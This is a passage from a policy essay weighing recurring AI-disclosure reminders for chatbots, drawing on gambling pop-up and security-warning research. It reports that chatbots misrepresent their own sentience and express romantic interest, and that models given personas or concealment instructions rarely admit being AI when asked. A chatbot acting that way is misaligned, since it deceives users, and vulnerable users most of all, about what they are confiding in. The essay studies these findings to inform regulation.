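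Bélisle-Pipon partly addresses this worry, because he also wants companies to transfer users in crisis to human professionals. A user who is told "I am an AI, and I'm connecting you to a counselor" isn't left alone like one who is told only "I am an AI." But most general-purpose chatbots have no counselor to connect users to, and a law that required only the AI disclosure would produce the notice that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear.

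The wording also matters because someone like Joshua Enneking, who allegedly expected a human to step in, urgently needs to know that nobody is monitoring the conversation and that he can reach a crisis line now.

Reminders sent at fixed intervals are badly suited to high-risk moments. According to Bélisle-Pipon, one complaint describes a final session of about four hours. Under a rule requiring a reminder every three hours, that user would have received only one after the opening notice, at a time unrelated to anything he had written.

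Bélisle-Pipon also proposes mandatory timeouts for extreme use, such as ten or more hours a day, perhaps with a cap on messages within 48 hours. A timeout doesn't depend on what users believe, so it might help someone who understands what the chatbot is but can't stop talking to it.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that time away from AI helps. The researchers randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness (regression coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). People who took the longer break also saw more people in person. Some wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally give to AI.

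Of these users, 84.4% used AI most often for productivity, so the trial mostly didn't cover people who confide in a chatbot. Someone with nobody else to ask may not benefit in the same way. Two weeks without AI is also a far bigger change than a message suggesting a break, which the user can dismiss.

Fang and colleagues found that people's outcomes after four weeks correlated with how much they chose to use the chatbot, rather than with the version they had been assigned. This could be because heavy use is harmful or because lonely people used the chatbot more.

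What a chatbot says may help make sessions long. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations lasted more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, and more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest by either the user or the chatbot. Users who are already absorbed may prompt such messages, so the correlation doesn't show that the messages lengthened the conversations. But if they did, stopping a chatbot from claiming to be sentient would do more than contradicting the claim with a reminder every three hours.

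### Pop-up messages in gambling

Gambling operators have used interruptions like these for years. A pop-up message stops play and shows how long the gambler has played, corrects a common error about the odds, or asks whether she is still in control. New Zealand requires gambling machines in venues to interrupt play at irregular intervals of no more than 30 minutes, much more often than current chatbot laws require reminders.

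*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies and measured effects in standard deviations, the unit also used for the pooled results on consent forms.

| Outcome | Examples of what the studies measured | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Number of bets, money spent, keeping to a limit | 0.505 (0.256 to 0.746) |
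| Cognition | Recall of the message, arousal, dissociation | 0.413 (0.115 to 0.707) |

An effect of 0.505 would mean that the average gambler who saw a message did better than about 69% of those who didn't, which is a respectable result for a pop-up. But the effects varied a lot between studies, and neither the setting nor the type of participant explained why.

Despite the word "cognition," the second row does not measure belief, since a gambler can remember a message and still think her machine is due for a win. A study cited in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* provides better evidence on belief. In that study, a banner explaining that outcomes were random reduced mistaken beliefs among both problem gamblers and others. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* also concludes that accurate information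 can correct such beliefs, but finds little evidence that correcting them changes behavior.

Later research is less encouraging about behavior. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reviewed nine studies of generic pop-ups, four of them in real gambling venues, and found the evidence mixed. Several studies found no benefit. In one, negative messages and messages that asked gamblers to evaluate themselves were associated with more gambling. In another, people who got warnings while winning made the fewest spins, but people who got them while losing didn't slow down.

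That last result is a reason to worry about putting reminders in the most intense part of a conversation. The warning had no effect on the losing gamblers, who presumably had the strongest reasons to stop. The study shows that the same message can work differently depending on how things are going for the reader, though one gambling study can't show that a person in despair would also ignore a chatbot's notice.

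The comparison with gambling works best for the break reminder that California requires for minors. Like a good gambling message, the reminder interrupts a long session and suggests an action. The comparison is weaker for the message "this is not a human", because most users already know that, while many gamblers misunderstand randomness. Stopping also saves a gambler money, but it is unclear whether a lonely person is better off after closing the chat.

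These results also provide little evidence about how well reminders work when repeated many times over months. Bjørseth and colleagues' result is about interrupting a session. They left out messages that operators spread over weeks or months, and they describe the effects they found as short-term.

Gambling research offers a useful way to test reminders. Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, designed a randomized trial that compared informative messages, self-appraisal messages and blank pop-ups, which interrupt play without giving the gambler any information. If chatbot researchers included a blank pop-up, they could find out whether a reminder's effect came from its words or from the pause, and a legislator who wanted only the pause could require it without the words.

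### Getting used to warnings

Computer security researchers have studied what happens when people see the same notice repeatedly. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which people's attention to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures. The review also cites a brain-scan study in which activity in areas that process images dropped considerably by the second time people saw a warning. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence of habituation in both brain responses and behavior.

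People can tune out even a warning they have never seen before. *When information security depends on font size* notes that habituation to familiar notifications can carry over to new ones that look similar. A chatbot's first reminder might therefore get little attention if it looks like the cookie notices and software update prompts that people routinely dismiss.

If attention to chatbot notices fell as fast as it did in the security experiment, the woman who talks to a chatbot for 25 minutes every evening would barely glance at most of the notices New York requires at the start of a conversation, from the first week on.

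Whether habituation matters depends on what the notices are for. These studies measured attention, not belief. If a user learned from the first notice that the chatbot is an AI, she doesn't need 15 seconds to read the thirtieth, and ignoring it doesn't mean she has forgotten. Security warnings are different because users have to make a new decision each time, about a new website or file. So habituation isn't a strong objection to a notice that only states a fact. It's a much stronger objection to Bores's idea that reminders will keep interrupting the process of becoming attached, because users have to notice a reminder for it to interrupt that process.

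Habituation also weakens the case against reminders. Users who no longer notice them are unlikely to despair or confide more because of them. Any harm would probably come from the first few reminders, or from one that stands out because it looks new or appears at a painful moment.

Better design can slow the decline. In two laboratory experiments, *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* found that fraud warnings made people take longer over mobile payments, particularly when the risk was moderate. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that varying a warning's appearance slows habituation, but also evidence that awareness alone isn't enough for people who lack the motivation or ability to act.

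### Alternatives to a fixed clock

Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. People asking for a recipe wouldn't see them, and the woman with the 25-minute sessions might get one when it was relevant. But this would concentrate reminders in the conversations where Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think they could do the most harm. Software would also have to recognize those conversations, and it would make mistakes. Until someone compares the two approaches, there's no good basis for requiring either.

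A company could vary the content of reminders as well as their appearance. One might state that the chatbot has no license, another might explain who can read the conversation, and a third might warn that nobody is monitoring it for emergencies. This would give the user a reason to keep reading them. A North Carolina bill that Frei and Sparzynski describe would require companion apps to disclose that they are statistical models that mimic conversation and do not feel emotions such as love. Unlike a reminder that the chatbot is not human, this disclosure addresses the belief that the chatbot cares. It would probably also upset some people more.

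Another option is to make chatbots answer truthfully when users ask what they are talking to. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, prefer this to reminders at intervals because users can enjoy a role-play and still check when they want to. Most of the team work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

They tested whether chatbots already do this by asking six models 20 versions of questions like "Are you a human?" under 35 sets of instructions, ten times each. With ordinary instructions to be a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were an AI nearly every time. When the instructions gave the model a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most models. When the instructions were not to say it was an AI, every model disclosed this less than 1.5% of the time. Disclosure stayed below 25% even when "Always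 disclose you are AI when asked" was added to those instructions.

The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are now old, and each test was a single question rather than a long conversation. Newer models may do better. But companion apps depend on personas, so chatbots seem to be least reliable at answering truthfully where users form the strongest attachments.

The standard Gausen and colleagues propose also does not fully address the therapeutic misconception. They distinguish questions about a chatbot's identity, which it must answer truthfully, from questions about its role. A chatbot may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a maths tutor?" because it can play those roles while being an AI. By the same logic, it could answer yes to "Are you my therapist?" A rule for mental health chatbots would need to cover licenses and confidentiality explicitly.

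Even a perfect answer only helps people who ask, so Gausen and colleagues see on-screen labels as useful for people who don't think to. The student who assumed that ChatGPT would keep her disclosures private, for example, had no doubts about it and so no reason to ask.

A statement about confidentiality, shown when a conversation turns personal, might have reached her. It also avoids part of Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objection, because "The company keeps this conversation, and a court could order it to hand it over" gives the user a reason to hold back. Nobody has tested this as a recurring notice either, and it might lead someone who most needs to talk about suicidal thoughts or abuse to tell nobody.

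Repeating this notice makes more sense than repeating the one lawmakers have chosen. The chatbot's identity doesn't change during a conversation, but a user faces a new decision each time she is about to type something she has never told anyone. At those moments, the notice would work more like a security warning, and the company would have to show it sparingly enough that she still read it.
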